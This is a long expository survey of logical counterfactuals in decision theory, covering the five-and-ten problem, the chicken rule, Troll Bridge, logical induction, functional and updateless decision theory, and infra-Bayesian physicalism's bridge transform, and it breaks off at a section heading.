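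On the accounts of Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, every counterpossible is true, because its "if" part holds in no possible world, so no world can make the whole statement false. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate the problem with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with a ruler and compass. Lewis and Stalnaker have to count as true both "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised", which sounds true, and "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured", which sounds false.

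Timothy Williamson defends this view, known as *vacuism*, because it keeps the logic of counterfactuals strong. It might be the best account of the English word "if", but Emmy can't make decisions with it. "If I took the $10, I would get $10" and "if I took the $10, I would get nothing" would both be true whenever she was going to take the $5. Chen's strongly deterministic theories likewise made every counterfactual that kept the laws vacuously true.

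The philosopher Matthias Jenny argued in 2018 that mathematicians already rely on nontrivial counterpossibles. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true however we interpret its terms. If one could, an algorithm could also decide whether any given program halts. But the claim that an algorithm could then decide every question of arithmetic is false. Computability theorists can evaluate such claims rigorously by asking what a computer could work out with a black box that answers questions about validity.

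This procedure works for comparing how hard problems are, but it doesn't carry over to f(x) = c. The black box gives *correct* answers that no algorithm could produce, so supposing it exists leaves all the facts about validity unchanged. Emmy, however, has to suppose that an ordinary program that finishes and returns b returned c instead.

A more general alternative is to allow *impossible worlds*, where impossible things are true. Daniel Nolan proposed that any possible world is more similar to ours than any impossible one, so adding impossible worlds doesn't affect ordinary counterfactuals. But if anything can happen in an impossible world, we may not be able to infer much about it. Huang and Wen therefore divide worlds into three layers. The innermost layer contains the possible worlds. The middle layer contains worlds that break some deep necessity but still obey classical logic, such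 as one where gold has atomic number 50. The outermost layer contains worlds that violate classical logic. We can then use classical logic to reason about gold with the wrong atomic number and conclude, for instance, that it would still be a metal.

A world where NOT returns 0 for an input of 0 could presumably go in the middle layer, as long as we give up enough arithmetic to avoid a contradiction. Huang and Wen's logic doesn't specify which arithmetic to give up. It evaluates a counterfactual with a *selection function*, which takes a world and a supposition and returns the worlds to consider. They show that their axioms prove exactly the formulas that are valid under this semantics, and that a procedure can decide which formulas are valid. But they take the selection function as given, and Emmy's whole difficulty is choosing which worlds it should return.

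### Searching for proofs

Decision theorists wanted counterfactuals that an agent could calculate, and several began with proofs. Let A be the agent's program and U the world program, which contains A and returns the amount the agent receives. We write A() and U() for the results of running these programs. In *proof-based decision theory*, the agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u", and takes the action with the highest u. Soares and Fallenstein note that this approach is attractive because nobody has to tell the agent where it is in the world. If U runs copies of A, any proof about U has to take them into account.

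The drawback is that this "if", like the one about the yachts, makes the statement true whenever its first half is false. The *five-and-ten problem* shows what can go wrong. An agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. In the informal version on the wiki page *5-and-10*, the agent supposes that it will take the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger amount, so it concludes that $5 is more than $10 and takes the $5.

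Demski and Garrabrant give a version with actual programs. The world returns 10 if A() = 10 and 5 if A() = 5. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs that taking the $5 leads to x and taking the $10 leads to y, where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

No honest proof should have x greater than y, so we would expect the agent to take the $10. It takes the $5, provided it searches for long enough. The reason is *Löb's theorem*, a result about formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Here P is the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument goes as follows:

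1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5, so A() = 5.
3. The world returns 5 when A() = 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A() = 10 is false, so "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is automatically true.
5. P is therefore true. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 use only the code of A and U, so the formal system can prove line 5 itself.
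7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
8. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

This is a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid, and P is true, but only because the agent takes the $5 and rejects the $10, which it does only because it has proved P. Thinking longer doesn't help, since the agent would only find more valid proofs.

This agent is slightly contrived, because it takes the $5 when it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. We could instead have it search shorter proofs first and act on the first suitable one it finds. In this simple world it would then take the $10, because the true payoffs are very easy to prove from U's code. But Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows why this isn't reliable. Suppose the world does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. A proof of the true payoffs has to work through the whole calculation,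 while a spurious proof can skip it, because in the spurious proof the agent never takes the $10, so the spurious proof can be shorter. If the long calculation ended in a payment of nothing, the agent might even make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

### Acting against proofs of one's own action

Vladimir Nesov suggested a remedy in which the agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if it can, takes that action immediately. People call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

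Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, uses it to solve *Newcomb's problem*. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box. It puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will take just that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. In Slepnev's world program, the predictor simply runs A, and the world then runs A again for the real choice. The agent follows these steps:

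1. If it can prove that it won't take some action, it takes that action.
2. Otherwise, it finds a payoff for each action by proving a statement of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u".
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

The agent can easily prove from U's code that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000. If it could also prove that taking one box leads to $42, the two payoffs would contradict each other, so it could prove that it won't take one box. But by the first step it would then immediately take one box, and the formal system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, the agent can't prove the $42 payoff, and it correctly takes one box.

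The agent still has only one possible action, but its formal system can't prove which, so the supposition no longer implies everything. This approach requires an *oracle*, a device that can tell whether any given statement has a proof, which no computer can do in general.

Benson-Tilsen proves that something like this rule is unavoidable for a certain class of agents. These agents have an oracle and try the possible payoffs for each action in a known order, keeping the first one they can prove. The order matters because an agent that can prove it won't take an action can prove any payoff for it. Benson-Tilsen shows that the only order that guarantees the best action starts with the highest possible payoff for every action. If the agent could then prove that it won't take an action, it would assign that action the highest payoff and have a reason to take it, much as Nesov's rule requires.

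Benson-Tilsen doesn't find this wholly satisfactory, because the agent deliberately sabotages its own self-knowledge. It isn't clear that an agent would keep the rule if it could delete it from its own code.

A bigger problem for Emmy is that the rule protects only suppositions about the agent that follows it. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", in a world where the payoff is 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". One can easily prove that this program doesn't return "Medium", and therefore also that if it did, the payoff would be 3, so proof search may select "Medium" as the best option. They wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if this program "chose" something else, any more than if a rock with "Low" written on it did. But Emmy wants to ask such questions about ordinary calculations. The system proves in a line or two that NOT returns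 1 for an input of 0, and NOT has no rule that would make it do the opposite of what is proved.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule can also fail on its own ground. *Troll Bridge*, a post by Demski about results due to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay where it is for 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Mathematicians are about as sure as they can be that it isn't. The agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing has a better payoff than staying, or at least as good a one, depending on how it breaks ties. It can reason like this:

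1. Suppose that I cross, and that it is provable that crossing gives −10.
2. I cross only because of a proof that crossing gives some other payoff, 10 or 0.
3. Arithmetic then proves conflicting things about what I actually do, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does give −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing gives −10, then crossing gives −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing gives −10.

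So the agent doesn't cross. This is understandable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, and the bridge is safe only if the system is consistent. But we would expect the agent to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it is certain there would be an explosion.

The agent's refusal to cross is harder to excuse in the probabilistic version. The agent now takes the action with the highest expected payoff, unless it gives some action a probability of zero, in which case it takes that action. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this exception. A similar proof makes the agent certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, however small a probability it gives to its own logic being unsound. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion had a payoff of -0.000001 instead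 of -10.

One commenter thought the reasoning was sane. If the agent crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, which would mean its logic was inconsistent, so it had better not cross. Demski replied that to judge a move in chess, a player has to work out what would follow from it on the board. Someone who starts with "I would have to be mad to play that, so the rest of my moves would be terrible" may avoid a good move only because they always avoid it. This reply seems right for chess, but it is less clear for the bridge, since the troll reacts to the agent's reasons.

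Another proposal is, roughly, that the real consequences of a false supposition are those with much shorter proofs than their opposites. This would make the $5 agent's argument harmless whenever the legitimate proof was shorter. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case where the proposal fails. Action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds, within some length limit, a proof that action 1 would pay 10. Intuitively, action 1 would pay 10, but there is a short proof that it would pay 0, and any proof that it would pay 10 is much longer.

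The short proof works backwards from the assumption that the agent takes action 1. It infers that the proof search must have succeeded, and derives a contradiction unless arithmetic is inconsistent. This is valid logic, but it changes the cause to fit the effect. An intervention avoids this by cutting the links between a variable and its causes. The post concludes that logic has no good equivalent of intervention yet.

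### Conditioning on an unfinished calculation

*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by how much the agent expects to receive, given that it takes the action. The usual formula for conditional probability is P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A). If the agent is certain that it won't take action A, this gives 0/0, which is undefined. An ideal Bayesian reasoner assigns probability zero to every provable falsehood, so it gets 0/0 for every action that it provably won't take.

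Real reasoners are in a better position because they haven't worked everything out. Someone can know a program's code and all the rules of logic without knowing what the program returns. This is called *logical uncertainty*. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the statements of a formal language, including statements about the outputs of long-running programs, and improves them over time. The algorithm, called a *logical inductor*, works like a betting market in which traders buy and sell statements. The prices serve as probabilities, and traders who bet well get richer.

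An agent could therefore condition on "A() = 10" before it knows what A returns. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that such an agent can still fail the five-and-ten problem. Suppose a trader starts with most of the money and bets that the payoff will be terrible if the agent takes the $10. The agent believes the market and takes the $5. Because the bet was conditional on the agent taking the $10, the bet is void and the trader loses nothing. The trader's bets about the $5 are perfectly accurate, so it doesn't lose money on those either and can repeat the strategy in every later round.

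This shows only that some logical inductors fail, and Garrabrant's trader is a worst case. According to a comment on the post, a logical inductor whose probabilities follow basic logic and that assigns probability 1 to proved statements handles this example, because the payoffs are easy to prove. But the logical inductor was meant for worlds where the agent can't prove the payoffs.

We could force the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It would then see the result of taking the $10 and learn to take it nearly every time. But an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, whereas an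 applicant who stole as a policy wouldn't get the job. Uncertainty about hardware faults doesn't solve the problem either. If an agent would turn right only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, then when it conditions on turning right, it learns what happens to damaged agents.

Garrabrant describes a case where exploration leads to a large loss. An agent chooses between $5 and $10, and gets a much bigger reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't tell when the agent is about to explore. In the agent's experience, taking the $10 always pays more and never changes the prediction. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 almost every time and misses the bigger reward.

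Demski later defended a modified form of conditioning. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a series of bets on which it is sure to lose. The two should therefore agree in real situations, but the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. On the troll's bridge, a proof that crossing is bad would lower the conditional expectation but wouldn't necessarily lower the counterfactual one. The agent could still cross, so line 5 of the argument would fail and there would be no such proof. Demski says that no concrete construction exists yet. The proposal needs rules that make the two expectations agree in practice without forcing them to be equal in every hypothetical case.

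The more recent *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* changes the agent's prior by applying Solomonoff's weighting to whole universes that include the agent. A universe where two players share a decision program has a shorter description than one that specifies each player separately, so it gets more weight. The agent's own action is then evidence about what similar agents will do. The paper calls this connection a *functional similarity* and proves that the weighting includes universes with arbitrarily strong functional similarities, whichever universal machine we choose. This could explain why an agent would cooperate with a copy of itself, without needing a diagram of which agents run which program. However, the approach still requires the agent to be unsure of its own action.

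That reliance limits every version of conditioning. Emmy can condition on different outputs of a program that hasn't finished, but once she knows that f(x) = b, she gives f(x) = c probability zero and can't condition on it. When she asks whether a world runs NOT, she has the same problem, because she finished that calculation long ago.

### Setting the output of an algorithm

In the remaining approach, we intervene on the output of an algorithm. A causal diagram of the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies has a node, or point, for each player's action, and no arrow connects the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* and its successor, *functional decision theory*, add a node for the output of the decision algorithm, with arrows to both actions. To evaluate "cooperate", we set this node to "cooperate" and follow the arrows, so both players cooperate. We then do the same for "defect"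 and compare the payoffs.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes the result as choosing what one's decision function should output, while remembering that the same function may be in use elsewhere. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* explains the relation the arrows stand for, which functional decision theory calls *subjunctive dependence*. Two decision processes are subjunctively dependent when they involve the same calculation. Sometimes this has a causal reason, as when one person does a sum and tells someone else the answer, and both act on it, but sometimes it doesn't, as when a predictor works out what the agent will do.

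Surgery has an advantage over conditioning in the *smoking lesion problem*, where a genetic lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Conditioning can make smoking look dangerous because smokers are more likely to have the lesion. But setting the output of one's decision function to "smoke" doesn't change one's genes, so functional decision theory recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski compares the agent that won't cross the bridge to someone who gives up smoking because of the correlation between smoking and the lesion.

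It matters that the node stands for a mathematical fact, because no ordinary intervention could change a fact such as 1 − 0 = 1. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also adds a variable to the usual causal equations, but its variable stands for the decision theory that an agent follows. Setting it represents something like an education programme that makes a whole population adopt one theory. This is an ordinary intervention, because people could have followed a different theory, and the equations determine what happens next.

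So where do the arrows from a mathematical node come from? Soares and Fallenstein identify several difficulties:

- The diagram has to show every place that runs the algorithm, even if someone has written it in another programming language or disguised it.
- Some processes depend on the algorithm only partly. An opponent might do the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The diagram then needs an arrow from the algorithm to the opponent's action and another from a source of randomness.
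- Other programs may be related to the algorithm without containing it, such as one that predicts the agent with a rough model. It is unclear how they should change.

They conclude that nobody has a satisfactory way to construct such a diagram from a detailed description of the world.

The last difficulty arises even for NOT. Suppose NOT returned 0 for an input of 0. The rule world calculates NOT as 1 − o, so perhaps 1 − 0 would also have to be 0. But then every other program that subtracts 0 from 1 should change as well, including banking software. If we leave subtraction alone, the rule world still sets m to 1, so our supposition makes no difference to the clearest example of a world that runs NOT. We can choose where to stop the change from spreading, but arithmetic doesn't determine that choice.

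Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley addressed a similar question in 2017 by extending causal models to mathematics. One of their examples concerns cicadas that emerge every 13 years. A common explanation is that 13 is prime, so the cicadas rarely coincide with predators that have shorter cycles. To say what difference the primeness of 13 makes, we have to consider what would happen if 13 weren't prime. Their method changes multiplication so that 13 has factors besides 1 and itself, holds as much of the rest of mathematics fixed as possible, and works out how this would affect the cicadas. This is closer to a usable method than a bare appeal to impossible worlds. It works best when we already know which mathematical fact matters to which physical one, as biologists think they do with the cicadas.

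Functional decision theory is usable under the same condition. Once someone has drawn the diagram, surgery on it is a definite procedure. It works even when the result of the calculation is already known, a case that neither conditioning nor the chicken rule can handle. But we can draw an arrow from NOT to m only if we already know that the world uses NOT to set m, which is what Emmy was trying to find out.

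## Finding a computation by changing its output

We could try to work in the other direction, using a logical counterfactual to test whether the world runs a computation A instead of starting with a diagram of where the world uses it. We suppose that A had a different output and ask whether the world would then be different. If it would, we conclude that the world runs A. Emmy could apply this test to any world program, as long as she could tell what would follow from the supposition.

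### Worlds that call the computation by name

The test is easy when the world program contains a line that calls A. Suppose the rule world's instruction were "m := NOT(o)". To see what would happen if NOT returned 0 for an input of 0, we replace that call with 0 wherever it appears. Then m becomes 0 instead of 1, so the world depends on NOT.

Early updateless decision theory starts from this case, but *Towards a New Decision Theory* also considers programs that don't call the reasoner's code S. A program might call a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, one that returns only the first bit of S's output, or one that agrees with S on some inputs. Choosing an output for S must affect these programs too. The reasoner has to recognise such connections, and Wei Dai leaves this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" whose workings remain an open problem. Dai suggests viewing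 the physical universe as a program that runs S, or as a mathematical object with S embedded in it. This is a reasonable placeholder in a decision theory, but it assumes what Emmy wants to find out.

The way someone writes the world program can also settle the answer in advance. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor calls S to decide whether to fill the second box. In another, the predictor's line contains the constant "one box", which is also what S returns. Both worlds pay $1,000,000. But if S returned "both boxes", the first world would pay $1,000 and the second $1,001,000. One commenter worried that updateless decision theory begs the question by choosing the first version. The reply was that the reasoner should consider all possible world programs and check which ones call it, but this helps only if we know what it means for a world to call something.

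### Constant programs

Vladimir Nesov, who suggested the chicken rule, argues that we shouldn't rely on such calls. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) begins with Slepnev's world program for Newcomb's problem, which calls the agent twice. If we replace each call with the agent's code, no part of the program stands out any longer as the thing the agent controls. The result is a *constant program*, which takes no input and whose code alone determines what it returns.

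In Nesov's second version, the predictor runs a program called agent2, which has the same output as the agent but may otherwise differ from it. If the agent searches the world program for its own code, it finds the real choice but misses the prediction, so it concludes that taking both boxes is worth an extra $1,000. A third version gives the world program an explicit parameter for the agent's action. Nesov thinks this is worse, because the agent may then treat the parameter as the only thing it controls. He recommends plugging everything in, ignoring where the parts were joined, and working out all the dependencies from scratch.

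The agent does this using proof-based decision theory, with some protection against spurious proofs. As long as it can't tell which action it will take, the consequences it proves for each action look like a description of a possible world.

Emmy can't rely on that ignorance when she looks for NOT, because she already knows that NOT(0) is 1. For any world program, she can therefore prove both "if NOT(0) = 0, then m = 0" and "if NOT(0) = 0, then m = 1".

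*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012), a follow-up to Nesov's post, suggests giving the agent a "Correlator", a module that searches for short proofs that two programs have similar source code and therefore the same output. This could connect two slightly different versions of NOT, but it might well miss agent2, whose source code needn't be anything like the agent's.

### Replacing A with a constant

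Another idea is to edit the program. In an online discussion, a mathematician and software developer who posts as reavowed proposed replacing A inside a larger program B with a program that returns a chosen constant. We can run the edited program to see what it returns, without supposing that A itself returned anything else. This replacement is like one of Icard's interventions, but it applies to every copy of a calculation at once.

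Another commenter replied that this doesn't avoid the problem of logical counterfactuals, because A can appear in B in several places and in modified but equivalent forms. Suppose we allow for this by considering every program C that is provably equivalent to B. The commenter pointed out that these two statements then amount to the same thing:

- "A returns 1" provably implies "B returns 2".
- Some program C is provably equivalent to B, and C returns 2 if we replace every exact copy of A in it with 1.

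To get from the first statement to the second, let C be the program "if A returns 1, return 2; otherwise, run B". The first statement implies that C always returns the same thing as B. If we replace A with 1, C returns 2. To get from the second statement to the first, suppose that A returns 1. Replacing A with 1 then doesn't change C's output, so C returns 2, and therefore B does too.

So with this much freedom, substitution is just provable implication, which is useless once we can prove what A returns. A construction by reavowed makes the cost easy to see. Let a be A's true output. We first make a program B′ by replacing every exact copy of A in B with some *other* program that returns a. Then we define

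C = B′ + x(A − a),

where x is any number we like. Since A returns a, the second term is zero, and C returns exactly what B does. But if we replace A with a different number k, the second term becomes x(k − a), and we can choose x to get any result.

For example, let A be NOT(0), so a is 1, and let B be a program that prints 7 without using NOT. Then C is 7 + x(NOT(0) − 1).

| x | C as written | C with NOT(0) replaced by 0 |
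|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 + 0 × (1 − 1) = 7 | 7 + 0 × (0 − 1) = 7 |
| 5 | 7 + 5 × (1 − 1) = 7 | 7 + 5 × (0 − 1) = 2 |
| −93 | 7 − 93 × (1 − 1) = 7 | 7 − 93 × (0 − 1) = 100 |

All three versions of C print 7, but their outputs would differ if NOT(0) were 0. We can rewrite the toy worlds in the same way. If we rewrite the constant world's 1 as 1 + (NOT(0) − 1), replacing NOT(0) with 0 changes m to 0, as it should in a world that runs NOT. If the rule world contains a call to NOT(0), replacing the call with 3 − 2 and setting x to 0 removes the dependence on NOT(0).

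Choosing x amounts to choosing what to hold fixed. Changing NOT(0) leaves B at 7 in the first row and B − 5A at 2 in the second. *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* gives a more familiar example, in which someone guesses heads and the coin lands tails. If we hold the coin fixed, they would have been right if they had guessed tails. If we instead hold fixed that the guess and the coin differ, the coin would have landed heads if they had guessed tails. We know this is silly because we have a causal model in which guesses don't affect coins. The post points out that we have no such model for logical uncertainty. The best we have is a joint probability distribution, which gives us no reason to hold one thing fixed rather than another.

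### Subprograms that are really there

As a remedy, reavowed suggested leaving B as it is and replacing only subprograms that B contains and that are provably equivalent to A. If B contains nothing equivalent to A, there is nothing to replace, and B's output stays the same. With this change, the program that prints 7 no longer depends on NOT(0).

This is still too permissive if A is a program without inputs. NOT(0) always returns 1, so the plain constant 1 is provably equivalent to it. If we replace the 1 in the constant world with 0, m changes, so the constant world would depend on NOT(0), as would nearly every other program containing a 1.

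We can avoid this by comparing whole functions. NOT and "always return 1" give different outputs for an input of 1, so the constant world's instruction isn't equivalent to NOT, while the rule world's 1 − o is. This gives a sensible answer for both worlds, but it relies on the table's row for o = 1, which makes it much the same as Chalmers's requirement, applied to program text. It also doesn't help with agent2, which has no inputs, because a constant equal to the agent's output would be just as equivalent to the agent as agent2 is. The agent can treat agent2 and the constant differently only because it can prove that agent2's output will match its own before it determines what either program returns.

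The other commenter raised a different objection, about what counts as a subprogram. Suppose the world is a Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead, where the number of live neighbours determines whether a cell is alive at the next step. The program text contains little besides instructions for counting neighbours and updating cells. But patterns of cells in the grid can form a working computer, which can run programs with subprograms of their own. Those subprograms don't appear anywhere in the text of the world program. At most, they are somewhere in its starting state, which is a long list of live and dead cells.

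In reply, reavowed agreed that identifying which structures implement a function is a deep problem, and didn't claim to have solved it, but argued that substitution didn't introduce it. An agent that follows functional decision theory would also have to recognise its own algorithm inside a Game of Life computer. This is a fair defence when comparing decision theories, but it doesn't help Emmy. Her original question was how to find the computer in a world program written in terms of particles, which is much like the Game of Life.

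### A 1 that an optimiser wrote

Simplifying the rule world's instruction produces the constant world. Suppose an optimiser, software that does fixed calculations in advance, made this change by evaluating NOT(0) and writing down the result. Does the constant world's 1 then depend on NOT(0) being 1?

It seems to, because if NOT(0) had been 0, the optimiser would have written a 0. But someone who had never heard of NOT could have typed the same program. Any criterion that depends only on the world program must give the same result in both cases.

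The answer depends on whether the optimiser is part of the world. If it is only part of how Emmy came up with her hypothesis, its work explains why she is considering this program but isn't part of the world the program describes. If the optimiser is part of the world, a complete world program has to include it. In that case the world did run NOT, when the optimiser evaluated it, and the later 1s are a record of the result.

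A record can depend on a computation without running it. If Emmy had reached a different conclusion this morning, her diary would contain a different sentence, but the diary doesn't do any reasoning. The second box in Newcomb's problem also depends on the agent's algorithm, because the predictor fills it or leaves it empty based on a prediction of what the algorithm will output. A decision theorist has good reason to include the box among the things that depend on the algorithm, since the agent cares about what is in it, but the box doesn't run the algorithm. So even if we could always tell what depends on A, we would still need to distinguish the places that run A from those that only store or use its result.

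### MacAskill's calculators

There may also be no fact about which function a physical process computes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill makes this objection to the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). He compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country that is identical, except that it shows a minus sign whenever we would expect none and leaves it out whenever we would expect one. For 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator shows 5 and the foreign one shows −5.

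If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If people in that country instead use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks no deeper fact settles which description is correct. If so, there is also no fact about whether a predictor runs the same algorithm as the agent, and functional decision theory doesn't determine what the agent should do.

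MacAskill grants that a good account of physical computation could answer this, but points out that on most such accounts, many physical processes run many algorithms at once. Suppose some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm. If the algorithm had a different output, the economy would be different too, even though the economy has nothing to do with the agent's choice.

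One commenter replied that the two calculators are clearly *isomorphic*, meaning that we can translate one into the other step by step, as if they used different number systems, so it doesn't matter whether we call their algorithms "the same". An agent that outputs "two-box" can recognise itself in a simulation that outputs "deux boîtes", because that translation is relevant to the problem. This is convincing when we already know what the outputs are for. But if we swap the meanings of 0 and 1 only in the output of NOT, it returns its input unchanged. If every such translation were acceptable, a world that runs NOT and a world that copies a bit would run the same computation.

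Another reply is that two calculators are connected in the relevant way if knowing one's output helps us work out the other's. The sign convention then makes no difference. This works only for calculations hard enough that knowing one output saves work, so it wouldn't find something as simple as NOT. Its defender thinks this limitation is acceptable, because an agent only has to find instances of itself, and it doesn't know its own output while it is still deciding.

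Demski, commenting on MacAskill's critique, accepts that the problem of many algorithms is one of the main obstacles to a satisfactory theory. But Demski thinks other questions also require a fact about which computations are running, such as whether an organism is suffering or which observer we might be. This is a reason to look for such a fact, though it doesn't show that there is one. Emmy's question also has no answer without one.

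### Why the test is circular

To apply the test, we have to decide what else would change if A's output were different. If nothing else would change, no world depends on A. If everything that follows logically would change, the B′ construction lets us get whatever answer we want. MacAskill describes another way for the change to spread too far. When he tries to imagine that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he gets a world with radically different laws of nature, because the laws rely on mathematics. Every world would then depend on that sum, so by our test, every world would contain it.

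The sensible answer is that the parts of the world that compute A should change, along with whatever they affect. But we wanted to use dependence to find those parts, and we can't judge dependence until we have found them.

All the proposals above assume at some point that the computation has already been located. Dai's easy case contains a call to S, and substitution requires a list of subprograms. The graphical version of updateless decision theory that Soares and Fallenstein describe assumes that one node represents the agent's algorithm. Kocurek says in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that even proponents of functional decision theory admit they lack a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. A better account wouldn't remove the circularity unless it also specified which physical processes correspond to which mathematical facts.

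Causal decision theory also starts from a causal structure that somebody has to supply, as Demski points out, but people can often discover causal structure by changing something and seeing what happens. Another commenter added that physics, described as a system with states and laws, has well-defined causal counterfactuals. Emmy can change o in the rule world, but she can't change NOT(0) to test its effects.

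Perhaps she could learn about dependence another way. Demski imagines a robot that plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might find it easier to infer that it controls its opponent than to work out that the two run on different computers and can't affect each other. It would then learn about the dependence without first locating its algorithm in the opponent. But this requires an output that varies, and in the toy worlds NOT only receives a 0, so m never changes.

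Emmy could instead find NOT first, by setting o to each value and checking m. She could then ask what would follow if NOT had a different output. This would be a sensible way to make a decision, but she would have found NOT without using the logical counterfactual.

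## Joint beliefs about mathematics and physics

To use a logical counterfactual as a test, we had to decide separately what else would change if a program's output were different. Vanessa Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), a theory developed with Alexander Appel, makes that decision part of the hypothesis about the world. A hypothesis is a joint belief about mathematics and physics, and it gives physical predictions for every output a program might have, including mathematically impossible ones. The main idea, which Kosoy explained informally in an interview with Filan (*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*), is that the universe runs a computation if the physical world would look different if the computation's output were different.

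A procedure called the *bridge transform* turns such a joint belief into a belief about which computations the world runs. Emmy could use it on a world made of particles without first finding a call to NOT in the program text.

### What a hypothesis contains

The theory starts with a finite list of programs, which might include NOT(0), a test of whether some large number is prime, and Emmy's own source code on various inputs. A mathematical possibility, y, assigns an output to every program on the list, and Γ is the set of all such possibilities, only one of which is correct. Γ has two elements, 0 and 1, if the list contains only NOT(0), and four if it also contains NOT(1). Each possibility also assigns an imaginary output to programs that never finish, which is harmless because nobody will ever see evidence about that output.

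Φ is the set of possible physical states, or of entire physical histories. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one might describe the world in terms of quantum fields and another in terms of tennis balls.

Kosoy and Appel represent the joint belief about Γ and Φ with *Knightian uncertainty*, which uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The reasoner doesn't consider any of them more likely than the others, and judges each option by the distribution under which it does worst. Kosoy gave Filan an example of why this can help. Suppose the even-numbered bits of a sequence follow a rule that the reasoner could learn, but it has no idea how the odd-numbered bits behave. If it assumes that the odd bits are fair coin tosses and they aren't, this mistake can stop it learning the rule for the even ones.

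A hypothesis Θ is a set of *contributions* over Γ and Φ. Contributions, used here for technical reasons, are like probability distributions except that their total can be less than 1. If Θ contains two contributions, it also contains every mixture of them, and if it contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one.

The last ingredient is α, the set of mathematical possibilities that the physical facts leave open. If every possibility in α gives the same output for a program, the physical facts fix that output and the world runs the program. Ogren, who revised the theory in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), uses the example of 7 × 9. If α contains one possibility where the answer is 16 and another where it is 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head or arranged 63 objects in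 a 7 by 9 grid.

### The bridge transform

The transform, Br(Θ), is a set of contributions θ over triples (y, α, x), where x is a physical state. A contribution θ belongs to it if it meets two conditions:

1. θ(y, α, x) is positive only if y ∈ α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution θₛ belongs to Θ, where θₛ(y′, x) is the sum of θ(y, α, x) over all y and α with s(y) = y′ and y′ ∈ α.

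The first condition requires that the physical facts not rule out the correct mathematics. The second tests whether α is too large. We take θ and replace each y with s(y), for any function s we like, while keeping α and the physical state fixed. We discard any weight for which the new mathematics falls outside α, and then forget α. The result must still belong to the original hypothesis, so we can change the mathematics freely within α without contradicting the hypothesis's claims about physics.

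This is a strong demand, because s can be any function. An element of Γ is a list of outputs for separate programs, and s can scramble whole lists without regard to which output belongs to which program. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the transform to quantum theory, comments that using every s "doesn't feel fully principled as of now". Kosoy and Appel say they justify the definition mostly by its mathematical properties. For example, if we treat α as the physical state and apply the transform again, we learn nothing new about which computations the world runs.

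### One program and a lamp

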